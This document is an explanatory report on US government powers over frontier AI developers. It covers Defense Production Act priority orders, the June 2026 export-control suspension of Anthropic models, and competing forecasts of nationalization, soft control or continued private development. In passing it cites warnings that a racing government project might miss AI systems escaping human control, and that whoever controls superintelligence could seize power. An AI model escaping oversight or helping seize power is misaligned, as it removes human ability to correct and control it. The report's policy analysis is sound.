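# Legal powers and early steps toward US government control of frontier AI developers

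## What government control of an AI developer would consist of

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability. The best-known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and none is government-owned. State control of such a lab means the US government can decide what it trains, releases, sells or withholds, regardless of who owns it. The Biden administration relied mostly on guidelines and voluntary agreements. The Trump administration has put the labs' products on classified military networks and asked to see new models before their public release. In June 2026, it kept one company's newest model off the market for about two weeks.

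Much of the recent push comes from worry about computer security. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned in 2026 that its Mythos model was very good at finding software flaws, and that officials have since grown more concerned that hackers could use such a model against critical computer networks. Money is another motive. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026), a hostile commentary, collects remarks from June 2026 in which Trump spoke of AI companies "giving back something to the public", possibly as shares.

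### Ownership, control and consolidation

Nationalization, strictly defined, is the transfer of a company or its key assets to government ownership, but people use the word more loosely in public debate. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026), Adam Thierer calls outright ownership "hard" nationalization and classes equity stakes and profit-sharing "partnerships" as "soft". Forecasters of AI policy also use "soft nationalization" more broadly, to mean growing government control over labs that stay privately owned. The broader sense is more useful because a shareholding alone may give the government little control.

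Controlling a company means making its decisions, which is separate from owning it. A government can hold shares, as the US government now does in the chipmaker Intel, and let managers run the company. It can also stop a product without holding any shares. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic, in which it held no stake, to cut off every foreign national from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for all its customers that day.

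Consolidation means bringing the work of several labs into one project under government direction. It is separate from nationalization, since a government could buy one lab and leave its rivals competing, or pool the staff and computers of four labs under contract without buying shares in any of them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a "US National Project" in which the government races to build advanced AI and to gain unilateral control over its development worldwide. The paper lists how a centralized project could bring in other developers as an open question. It contrasts the National Project with a "Light-Touch" scenario, in which private companies keep developing AI and the state intervenes little. Most of the roles a government can play toward a lab fall somewhere between these two scenarios.

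### What there is to control

Tallis, a hypothetical lab used here as an example, employs 2,000 people, several hundred of them foreign nationals, and rents its computers from a cloud company. It sells one model, has a second ready for release, and is training a third.

Tallis's most valuable asset is its model weights, the files of learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model without Tallis's permission. A government may want a copy, or it may only want to keep others from getting one. The second aim is already policy. A presidential memo directs national security agencies to protect the most advanced models, and the data centers they run on, against foreign rivals, as DiMolfetta reported in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026).

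Weights are useless without computing power, meaning the chips and data centers that train and run models. A cloud company owns the machines Tallis uses, so an official who wanted to redirect them might go to that company without ever speaking to Tallis. Staff are harder to control. The government can bar certain people from the work, and the June directive covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, but it is harder to make an engineer stay who wants to resign.

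The rest of what a government might want to control is the developer's decisions about training, release and terms of sale. Training decisions determine the next model's size, the data it learns from, and the requests it learns to refuse. Release decisions determine whether a finished model is released, when, and to whom. The terms of sale cover price, the order in which customers are served, and permitted uses. Military buyers care a good deal about permitted uses, and some contracts contain an "any lawful use" clause, which lets the government use a product for any legal purpose without limits set by the seller.

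### From customer to owner

The table sets out six roles that the government could play toward Tallis, from the most distant to the closest.

| Role of the government | What it could decide at Tallis | What would stay out of its reach |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer | The terms of its own purchases, if Tallis agrees to them | Everything else |
| Priority customer | Whose order Tallis fills first, and so the use of some computing power | Weights, staff, training, releases, most terms for other buyers |
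| Gatekeeper over releases | When the second model goes out and who may use it | Weights, computing power, prices and, at least formally, training |
| Shareholder | Whatever its votes or vetoes cover, which may be nothing | Whatever they do not cover |
| Director of operations | Training, releases, sales, the use of computers, the assignment of staff | Title to the company and its weights; staff who resign |
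| Owner | Everything that belongs to Tallis, including the weights | The rented machines; staff who resign |

When the government is an ordinary customer, it has to bargain like any other buyer. Eight technology companies, including Google, Nvidia and SpaceX, agreed to put their AI on the Defense Department's classified networks for "lawful operational use", according to the South China Morning Post's *US Pentagon signs AI deals with Google, Nvidia and SpaceX*. A similar contract could put a working copy of Tallis's model on military computers, but it would give the department no say over what Tallis trains next or sells to other customers. If Tallis refused the terms, the department would have to buy elsewhere, though a buyer that large can make refusal expensive.

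The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president direct and finance private production for national defense. It provides for priority-rated orders, which a company must fill before its other business. If Tallis could serve only half its customers, such an order would determine which half had to wait. The third model's training would continue as planned unless filling the order used up the machines it needed.

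Gatekeeping grew faster than any other role in 2026, and it is easy to confuse with inspection. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to share early versions of their models with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests them before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. A gatekeeper needs to know what a model can do, and an inspector can find that out, but Tallis could still release the model whatever the inspector found. The accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September also leaves release decisions to the companies. They promised to work with "independent auditors", but *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes the standards as voluntary.

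In June, at the administration's request, OpenAI offered its new GPT-5.6 Sol model only to customers that the administration had approved, roughly 20 at first. The company said this process should not become the long-term default. Three weeks later CNBC reported, in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), that officials were choosing which companies could use the latest models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made for themselves. CNBC relied on two unnamed sources, and a White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve private companies' releases. Both accounts could be accurate, because choosing the first customers for Tallis's second model is a narrower power than forbidding its release, though for a few weeks the effect on Tallis might be similar.

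A government that controls a model's release can also gain some influence over its training. When the controls on Fable 5 ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that the model had "alignment" with US interests, Fortune (2026) reported. The remark is vague, but a lab that loses sales every day its model is off the market has a strong reason to make whatever changes will get the model released again.

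Becoming a shareholder often gives the government only limited control. OpenAI reportedly offered the government 5% of the company in July 2026, a stake worth about $42.6 billion at its $852 billion valuation. A holder of 5% of the ordinary shares can be outvoted whenever the other owners agree, and non-voting shares carry no vote. If the government held the 50% stake in large AI companies that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed, no board could normally win a vote against it. A golden share gives its holder a veto over named decisions, whatever its economic size. If Tallis issued one that covered the sale of its weights abroad, the government could block that sale but would have no say over anything else. A shareholder may therefore have much less control than a gatekeeper who owns nothing, and the order of the table is only a rough guide to how much control each arrangement gives.

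A director of operations would tell Tallis to drop its consumer product, use its rented computers to work on a model for finding software flaws, and keep uncleared staff out of the building. Private investors would still own the company. No federal agency had that role at any frontier lab as of early December 2026. If the government then bought all the shares, it would gain title to the weights and a right to any remaining profit, but it would have little more control over daily work, and the cloud company would still own the computers. An owner that left the old managers in charge would have less influence over the third model than the director had.

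### Where the power has to come from

Tallis can consent to any of this, but if it does not, the government needs legal authority. A president can get that authority only from a statute passed by Congress or from the Constitution. The Supreme Court applied this rule in 1952 when it undid President Truman's seizure of the steel mills. The Constitution makes the president commander in chief and head of the executive branch, but it leaves lawmaking and the spending of public money to Congress. An executive order, which is a written instruction from the president to federal officials, can use existing powers but cannot create new ones.

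Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gives instructions to officials who work for the president but leaves participation by the labs voluntary. Trump signed it on June 2, 2026. It opens by citing the Constitution and the laws of the United States in general as its basis, without naming a particular statute. It directs the head of the National Security Agency to determine which models count as "covered frontier models" based on their hacking abilities, and it directs the Treasury to help set up a clearinghouse for software flaws. Labs may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and they may help the government choose those partners. Section 3(c) says that nothing in Section 3 authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models.

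That disclaimer governs only how officials may read one section of the order, and a later clause preserves whatever authority the law already gives each department. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used its existing authority over exports against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

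It is therefore hard for outsiders to judge whether a lab has freely consented. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 Sol two weeks after its chief rival received a binding directive, and it very likely had that directive in mind. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who has co-written a bill to regulate AI, complained that the administration was picking customers company by company with "No law. No process. No oversight." A voluntary arrangement needs no statute, but a lab is formally free to leave it, so a government that wants lasting control will eventually want a power that a court would uphold.

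Under the major questions doctrine, courts also require the executive branch to have clear authorization from Congress before it uses a power of vast economic or political significance. If a statute is vague or merely could be read to grant such a power, a court applying the doctrine will hold that Congress did not grant it.

### Events from July 2025 to December 2026

- July 14, 2025: The Department of Defense announces contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.
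- August 2025: The federal government takes a stake in Intel.
- November 24, 2025: Trump signs an order creating the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy effort to turn government data into scientific discoveries with the help of companies and universities, as Beaumont (2025) reported.
- December 18, 2025: Representatives of 24 technology companies meet officials about the Genesis Mission, according to Long (2025), in *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump's science directives*.
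- Early 2026: Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labels Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and lawsuits follow, as the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* recounts.
- April 2026: Anthropic gives a handful of partners access to its Mythos model.
- By early May 2026: Eight companies agree to deploy AI on classified military networks.
- Early May 2026: Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to share models with the Commerce Department before release.
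- June 2, 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409.
- June 10, 2026: Trump says he will soon meet AI executives to discuss sharing the companies' wealth with the public.
- June 12, 2026: An export-control directive leads Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5.
- June 26, 2026: OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 Sol to approved customers, and the government allows a limited release of Mythos 5.
- June 30, 2026: The government lifts its controls on Fable 5, and Anthropic restores access the next day.
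- July 2, 2026: The Financial Times reports that OpenAI has offered the government a 5% stake.
- Mid-July 2026: The White House launches the clearinghouse for software flaws.
- August 4, 2026: A White House meeting with AI companies produces an unpublished voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*.
- September 29, 2026: Trump and six AI companies sign a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported.
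- Early December 2026: None of the major federal bills on frontier AI, Trahan's among them, has become law.

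## Three forecasts: a single state project, gradual control, or lasting private control

Forecasters disagree about which of these roles the US government will play. Some expect it to merge the leading labs into a single project under federal direction. Others expect officials to add controls one at a time while the labs stay privately owned. Still others expect the companies to keep running frontier AI, perhaps in partnership with the government. The main versions of all three forecasts date from 2024 and 2025, so the events of 2026 partly test them.

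### A single state project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast of consolidation in June 2024. In *IV. The Project*, from his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence, or AI much smarter than humans, to follow soon after AGI. He was predicting the project more than advocating it, and wrote that he would almost never support heavy government involvement in an industry.

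Aschenbrenner's argument starts from military power. If a lead of a few months in superintelligence could decide a war, and most of the US arsenal could be obsolete by the early 2030s, officials would come to see an AI lab much as they see a maker of nuclear weapons and would want to know who commands it. He thought that a chief executive with sole control of superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government. He had little faith in the labs' own safeguards, which he said "collapsed the first time they were tested". He presumably meant the OpenAI board, which fired Sam Altman in 2023 and took him back within days. Courts, constitutional checks and soldiers' refusal to follow illegal orders have a much longer record than the labs' safeguards.

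Aschenbrenner thought security alone would be enough to require the project. He doubted that a private company could protect its weights from Chinese intelligence without help from American agencies. That help would bring intrusive vetting, constant monitoring of researchers and guards at the data centers. He also thought a single project would be safer, because competing labs would be reluctant to pause when a test result looked worrying, while a single project with a clear lead could wait a few months. He admitted that he was not confident the government would handle this competently, but he expected startups to do worse.

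Aschenbrenner also expected the government to do very little for years and then a great deal at once. After Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about atomic bombs in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi got only $6,000 for his research, and the full effort to build a bomb did not begin until December 1941. In early 2020, Congress went from doing almost nothing about Covid to spending trillions of dollars within weeks. The comparisons are reasonable, but the forecast is hard to test early, because little government action in 2026 is what Aschenbrenner would expect just before a sudden change.

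Aschenbrenner also left the form of the project flexible, writing that it need not be "literal nationalization". The labs might relate to the Defense Department as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or they might agree more or less "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his) to merge and enter a joint venture with the government and the big cloud companies. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, reads the essay as a call for the largest peacetime industrial nationalization in American history. That is too strong for the joint venture, which would consolidate the labs without transferring ownership, and much too strong for a set of defense contracts. In this forecast, unlike the others, the labs stop competing and work on one program.

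Aschenbrenner expected the mood in Washington to turn somber around 2026 or 2027, after the first frightening demonstrations of what AI could do, such as the autonomous hacking of critical systems. Anthropic's Mythos model fits that description fairly well, and the June executive order and export controls followed within about two months of its limited release.

The idea of a state project reached Washington even sooner. In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI", named after the wartime program that built the atomic bomb. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), based on a year's work on how to set up and secure such a project, records that recommendation. It also contains the claim that China has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. Aschenbrenner had thought that discovering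 this might finally move Congress to act.

The single state project had not appeared by early December 2026. The leading labs were still competing, Congress had not voted trillions of dollars for chips and power, and no merged research team had moved to a secure site. Aschenbrenner has been right about the alarm so far, and the response he forecast still has two years to happen.

Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extinction risk from AI, describe three routes to what they call a US National Project. The government could nationalize the existing developers, build its own project, or form a public-private partnership. They say a partnership could begin with the modest aim of keeping the US ahead and become a fully nationalized project later, once officials want a decisive military advantage over every other country. The government might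 also back one developer and leave out the others.

In most versions, a successful project would have to absorb friendly rivals and block hostile ones. Barnett and Scher list what might persuade a lab to join: patriotism, money, computing power, good data, help with security and relief from bureaucracy. The government could also threaten to use its legal powers, and they suggest Title I of the Defense Production Act as one possible tool. They note that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo Program each cost about half a percent of US economic output in their peak years. The same share of a roughly $30 trillion economy would be about $150 billion a year.

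Barnett and Scher think the government is likely to pursue a strategy of this kind, and that doing so would be a terrible mistake. A project racing to build superintelligence would have little time to notice that its systems were escaping human control. China might respond by joining the race or sabotaging American data centers, and whoever ran a successful project could use it to seize power at home. Barnett and Scher would prefer an international agreement that halts dangerous AI development. They also consider continued private development extremely unsafe, and they have seen no credible account of how it could last, because they expect governments to step in once AI has enough military and economic importance.

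### Control added one lever at a time

Proponents of soft nationalization also think that governments will step in, but they doubt that the US will need to merge or buy the labs. They proposed the idea in 2024, partly in response to predictions of a new Manhattan Project. In their account, officials have fairly specific worries, such as Chinese access to advanced models, the use of AI to design biological weapons, or a military that falls behind. Officials respond to each worry with a measure less drastic than a takeover, and choose a stronger one if the first is not enough.

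The possible measures, or levers, fall into thirteen groups. Each runs from something close to ordinary regulation to something close to ownership.

| Subject of control | A light version | A heavy version |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Regular reports on incidents | Officials stationed permanently inside the lab |
| Management | Government advisers | Government choice of executives |
| Joint work | One-off contracts | A federal agency that absorbs key teams |
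| Training | Notice of large training runs | A ban on runs above a set size |
| Customers | Disclosure of major customers | A government agency as sole distributor |
| Uses | Reports on misuse | Bans on particular uses |
| Computing power | Reports on chip holdings | Government ownership of the largest clusters |
| Staff | Security clearances | Conscription of key researchers |
| Research findings | Secrecy for selected work | Government ownership of discoveries |
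| Cybersecurity | Reports of break-ins | Mandatory practices and government audits |
| Containment | Isolated testing | A federal power to switch a system off |
| Shares | A minority stake | A complete buyout |
| Profits | Special tax rules | A cap on investors' returns |

The case against a full takeover rests partly on the AI industry's size and its ties to other businesses. Unlike nuclear research in 1942, which had no customers, frontier AI had drawn more than $1 trillion of private money by 2024 and employed tens of thousands of people. Several leading labs were part of companies, such as Google and Meta, that were each worth over $1 trillion. The government could not easily separate Google's AI lab from the rest of the company, because Google builds its search engine and other products around the same models. American officials also tend to credit competition for the country's lead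 in AI, and a takeover would end much of that competition.

Three hypothetical cases show how the government might combine the levers. If China and Saudi Arabia lured away hundreds of American researchers with enormous salaries, the government might restrict the travel of key staff, place liaison officials in the labs and pay for joint research. If China made a breakthrough in autonomous drone swarms, the government might demand security clearances, seats on company boards and permits for the newest chips. The forecasters expect nationalization only in the hardest case, in which a small biotechnology company's AI makes it easy to design viruses that target one ethnic group. The government then buys the company, takes over its staff and bans similar research elsewhere, but the rest of the AI industry stays private.

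Much of what happened in 2026 fits the forecast of gradual control, from the government's early access to new models to the export controls of June. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, published that month, says soft nationalization is "already underway" and divides it into three stages. First, the government gains visibility into the labs through testing and reporting. Next, it makes permission conditional, with a say over who may use a model and whether its weights may leave the company. In the last stage, the labs do classified work in secure facilities and come to depend on defense contracts. The article treats formal seizure as a serious option only if these measures fail or after a crisis.

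The Cairo Review describes four kinds of event that could speed up the move toward government control. A model might cross a widely recognized danger threshold, as Mythos arguably did. The government might learn too late about a major training run. The armed forces might become so dependent on a model that they insist on assured access and a right to override the lab. Or China might achieve a breakthrough of its own. Without such an event, The Cairo Review expects the labs to end up resembling defense contractors, with private owners, security-cleared staff and an obligation to put the government first in an emergency.

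The dispute over Fable 5 in June suggests that this process may be less orderly than a sequence of stages. Amazon's cloud division reportedly warned officials that users could get around the model's safeguards, while Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited. Cloud companies, labs, intelligence agencies and the White House then seem to have improvised a decision. After that experience, officials may well ask for clearer powers next time. But the government lifted its controls on Fable 5 after less than three weeks, which is hard to reconcile with forecasts of steadily growing control.

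Critics object that the forecasters argue against a takeover as if AI were an ordinary industry. A president who believed that superintelligence was a year away, and that it could end American power or human life, would worry much less about lawsuits and share prices. The forecasters reply that officials will take perhaps three to five years to become that concerned, and will try many less drastic measures in the meantime. By then, they argue, the government might control everything it cares about, and ownership would add little. This reply is persuasive if AI advances gradually, but Aschenbrenner expected rapid progress. The two forecasts therefore differ partly in how much warning they expect Washington to get.

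The word "nationalization" is also too loose. "Soft nationalization" is a useful term only if it means that a lab can no longer refuse the government's important demands and still carry on with its business. If a single defense contract counted, the forecast would have come true years ago, and the term would also apply to companies that sell the military boots or office software.

### Private companies as lasting partners

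In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, calls both nationalization and a fully state-run project "very unlikely". He argues that buying the companies at market price would cost trillions of dollars, and that taking them without paying would provoke fierce legal and political opposition. He also thinks the US government has limited capacity for such a takeover, having had little interest in large nationalizations, or practice at them, for decades. The financial crisis of 2008 is a partial exception, since the government took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and later held a majority of General Motors, but those companies were failing.

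The stock market is another reason for the government to hold back. When Belfield was writing, technology companies made up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, and investors had already priced in large profits from AI. A takeover that stopped the companies from earning those profits could bring down the whole market and many voters' retirement savings. Executives and researchers hold much of their pay in shares, so they would have their own reasons to fight a takeover.

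Belfield also thinks the government would want willing partners. The companies have the talent, the data and experience running huge clusters of chips, and a company that joins unwillingly can hold back its best people or spend years in litigation. Belfield reads the Defense Production Act as a law about whose orders a company fills first, which would make it poorly suited to directing research. He thinks the government would be most likely to get the companies' active help through an arrangement that lets them keep profiting from frontier AI.

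He proposes a partnership between the US, its allies and private companies, modeled on the program that built the F-35 fighter. Lockheed Martin leads that program, with subcontractors from several countries. The AI version would start when the participating governments agreed on a pilot and ordered a future generation of chips in advance. The partners would use the chips to train one frontier model. If that went well, they would build larger clusters and later absorb the remaining private and national projects, with chipmakers selling their best products first, or eventually only, to the partnership. Agreements with rival countries would come last.

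By that point, most or all of the largest training runs could be happening inside one project, and Belfield expects the US government to be its main decision-maker. The companies would join by consent and keep their owners and profits, an arrangement close to Aschenbrenner's joint venture. Belfield and Aschenbrenner disagree much more about urgency, and about whether allies should have a real part in the project, than about whether frontier AI will remain in separate private projects forever.

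Belfield compares his allied partnership with a purely private project and a purely national one on seven qualities. He ranks the private project last for legitimacy, security and safety, but first for feasibility, since several such projects already exist. The national project ranks first for security but last for peacefulness and resistance to misuse. The partnership ranks first on five of the seven qualities and last on feasibility. These rankings are Belfield's own judgments, which he presents as a contribution to an unsettled debate. They also depend on his assumption that progress will keep requiring far more computing power, until a single cluster costs hundreds of billions of dollars and a company must risk its survival to build one. If companies can keep paying for frontier training themselves, they have much less reason to join the partnership.

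In a stronger version of the forecast, the labs stay independent, with the state as a customer and light regulator. Some evidence from 2026 supports this, since the June executive order and the September accord both leave participation voluntary and Congress has passed no major bill on frontier AI. But many people who favor this outcome say the country must choose it, which suggests they do not expect it to happen by itself.

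### Whether the public should own AI

In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) calls for the government to take over the companies and describes AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few oligarchs. He points out that Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% and still works on it. Outsiders cannot see inside the labs, so they cannot tell whether such warnings are sincere or meant to excite investors before a stock-market listing. Ackerman sees either possibility as a reason to remove the owners.

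Ackerman also attacks a draft bill that Anthropic supports, which he says would let regulators block a model that might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. He treats this as permission to kill up to 50. That reading is harsh, since a threshold for blocking a release does not make smaller harms lawful. But the bill would still leave a private company to judge many serious risks on its own.

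Many readers took the column for a call to bail out the industry. Three days later, in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), Ackerman wrote that he wanted the owners to get nothing. He called the matter "a sovereignty question", meaning that the public should hold such power rather than a few rich men, and he named the Defense Production Act as the legal means. He had not known that France paid owners heavily when it nationalized their companies in the 1980s. A requirement to pay the owners would defeat his plan, though not his moral argument. The plan also relies on a much broader reading of the act than Belfield's.

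Other supporters of public ownership care more about who gets the money. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that the public should own the labs' models because they were built from the collective work of humanity. It adds that if taxpayers have to rescue the industry when its bubble bursts, they should get the companies in return. Senator Bernie Sanders uses the same argument about collective knowledge to defend his plan for a 50% public stake. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders support public ownership only if the companies fail to win over investors. They think publicly owned models could serve democratic values, and cite a long American history of developing technology for the public good, from space to telecommunications.

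Not all socialists support nationalizing AI. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that employers value AI because it makes labor cheaper and turns skilled jobs into unskilled ones, and that it would do the same under public ownership. This objection also bears on Ackerman's argument. If the government seized Anthropic and kept selling its models to employers, it would collect the revenue, but workers might notice little difference.

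Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, opposes every form of government control over AI companies, including minority stakes. His first concern is innovation, because competing companies try many ideas and discover which ones work, whereas a government that owns part of the industry has to decide in advance which companies and designs to support. He expects the favored companies to focus on pleasing politicians. The economist Alfred Kahn observed in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry gradually comes to protect the companies already in it. Kahn later ran the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set airline routes and prices, and concluded that the only remedy was to abolish the board.

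Thierer's argument about competition applies better to AI products than to frontier development. Thousands of companies can build applications, but Belfield counted only five to ten at the frontier that regulators would need to watch, because few others can afford the computers. A public takeover would therefore eliminate less competition than Thierer suggests, though merging those few companies would end an intense rivalry.

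Thierer's argument about speech is stronger. People increasingly get information from AI models, and a government with power over a lab could press it to change what its models say about politics. Thierer points to Brendan Carr, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who threatened broadcasters' licenses over coverage he disliked. Greg Lukianoff, who runs the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, fears that a state monopoly on advanced AI would let officials distort knowledge as well as censor it. This objection also applies to Aschenbrenner's project. He trusted constitutional checks to restrain the government, but they have never been tested against a government that controlled its citizens' main source of information.

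There are also legal and financial objections. The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog at Reason (2026), argues that taking half of the companies' stock would violate the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property without just compensation. The Washington Examiner's *Don’t fall for Bernie Sanders’s authoritarian AI power grab* values half the stock of the top seven AI companies at about $2.5 trillion.

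Neither party is united on the question. David Sacks, Trump's former chief AI adviser, called the Sanders proposal a "stupidity tax" (Ma 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*), while Trump hinted that he liked the idea of public stakes. Sacks has warned conservatives that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" already in progress.

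Sacks also charges that the labs' own warnings invite nationalization. By this reasoning, a company that compares its product to a nuclear weapon should not be surprised when the government treats it like one. The Cairo Review develops the argument further, saying that Anthropic conceded the main premise of state control when it withheld Mythos from the public. If some capabilities are too dangerous for an ordinary launch, officials will ask why a company should decide who gets them. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, has a commercial interest in selling AI chips and rejects the nuclear comparison altogether. He notes that he recommends his chips to his family but would not recommend atomic bombs to anybody. Sacks's charge concerns the labs' political interests and is weak evidence about whether their warnings are true. If they are true, a lab that kept quiet to protect its independence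 would be hiding a danger from the public.

Some executives have publicly discussed a government takeover. According to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*, Altman said in early 2026 that it might be better if building AGI were a government project, but that nationalization did not look very likely on the current trajectory. Fortune (2026) reported that Alex Karp, who runs the defense software company Palantir, told an audience he had been warning technology chiefs for six months that "we're going to be nationalized". Karp blamed companies that boast of replacing workers with AI.

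### Published odds

These forecasters and executives stated their odds in words, without percentages.

| Who | When | Event | Stated likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | A government AGI project, by 2027 or 2028 | "inevitable" |
| Belfield | September 2024 | Nationalization or a fully state-run project | "very unlikely" |
| Barnett and Scher | May 2025 | Government pursuit of a US National Project | "likely" |
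| Altman | Early 2026 | Nationalization of AI companies | Not very likely on the current trajectory |
| Karp | June 2026 | Nationalization of technology companies | "we're going to be nationalized" |
| The Cairo Review | June 2026 | Formal nationalization | The US is "not close" to it |

The statements conflict less than they seem to. If the labs formed a joint venture with the Defense Department in 2028 and kept their shareholders, Aschenbrenner's forecast could count as correct, and Belfield would not have been wrong about nationalization. "Very unlikely" might mean a 10% chance or a 1% chance, and only Aschenbrenner gave a date. Karp was trying to change how other executives behave, so his confident forecast is probably the least reliable.

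### Where the forecasts part

Five disputed questions separate the forecasts, and evidence from 2025 and 2026 bears on each of them.

- **What can existing law compel?** Ackerman's confiscation requires a very broad reading of the Defense Production Act, and one of Barnett and Scher's routes for bringing labs into a National Project uses the same law. If the act mainly lets the government move to the front of the queue, as Belfield thinks, a president who wants more must find another statute or bargain with the companies.
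- **Does pressure work without a court victory?** Gradual control is easiest if labs give way to demands that no judge has approved. A lab that refuses, sues and keeps its customers would show other labs that they can do the same.
- **Do contracts and shares add up to control?** Holders of the soft nationalization forecast expect a lab's dependence on the government to grow with each deal. It is also possible for the government to remain a large customer and a small shareholder for decades without ever deciding what a lab trains.
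- **Could a government run a lab?** Much of a lab's value lies in a small number of researchers who are hard to replace, as jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, argues. If they would leave after a takeover, officials have a strong reason to prefer partnership, however much legal power they have.
- **Will Congress act?** Aschenbrenner expected Congress to pay for the project and to provide some checks on it. Without new legislation, a president has to work with older laws and the companies' consent, which favors gradual control or continued private control over a single state project.

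## What the Defense Production Act can and cannot compel

Belfield thinks the Defense Production Act mainly determines whose orders a company fills first. That is much closer to what the act allows than Ackerman's proposal to use it to confiscate the labs, although one broadly worded clause gives the government more power than Belfield suggests.

Congress passed the act in September 1950, in the first months of the Korean War. It had seven parts, called titles, and three remain. Title I lets the president put defense orders ahead of a company's other business. Title III lets the president pay companies to expand production. Title VII covers demands for information, cooperation between companies, and the act's expiry date. The other four titles, which included a power to requisition property, expired in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending.

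"National defense" has a wide meaning in practice. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) recounts that presidents have used the act for everything from missile production to deliveries of baby formula. Grabow's *The Defense Production Act* (2026), written for the Cato Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, calls the act a "general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention". A president would therefore have little trouble finding a defense purpose for an order to an AI lab, but it is harder to determine what the order could demand.

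### Title I: orders that a company must fill

Section 101 of the act (*Priority in contracts and orders* in the U.S. Code) gives the president three powers. The president can require a company to perform a defense contract before any other contract and, to secure that priority, can require anyone capable of performing such a contract to accept it. The president can also "allocate materials, services, and facilities" in whatever manner and on whatever conditions the president considers necessary or appropriate for national defense. The priority power does not cover employment contracts, so the president cannot use it to order an engineer to work for a lab or the army.

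Officials constantly use the priority power by placing priority-rated orders. The Commerce Department runs the system for industrial goods and lets other agencies rate their own orders. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2025), an order rated DO goes ahead of all unrated orders, and an order rated DX goes ahead of DO orders too. Every rated order must name a delivery date. A supplier has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order in writing and 10 for a DX order, though in an emergency the limit can be as short as six hours.

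The rating also extends to suppliers. If Tallis, the hypothetical lab from earlier, needed more computing time to fill a rated order, it would have to place a rated order with its cloud company. Some of the cloud company's other customers might then have to wait as well.

A supplier must normally accept a rated order, and may not charge more or impose different terms than it would for a comparable ordinary order. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance and rejection of rated orders* (2019) gives several grounds for refusal, which were unchanged in May 2025. Three of them matter to an AI lab:

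- The buyer will not meet the supplier's "regularly established terms of sale or payment".
- The order is for an item that the supplier does not sell, or a service that it does not perform.
- The supplier makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in the past two years.

The Commerce Department changed this part of its rules again in July 2026, according to the government's online edition (eCFR, *Defense Priorities and Allocations System*, 2026). In the earlier versions, every ground for refusal applied "unless otherwise directed by Commerce", so the department could withdraw any of them. But it could not use a regulation to demand something the act does not authorize.

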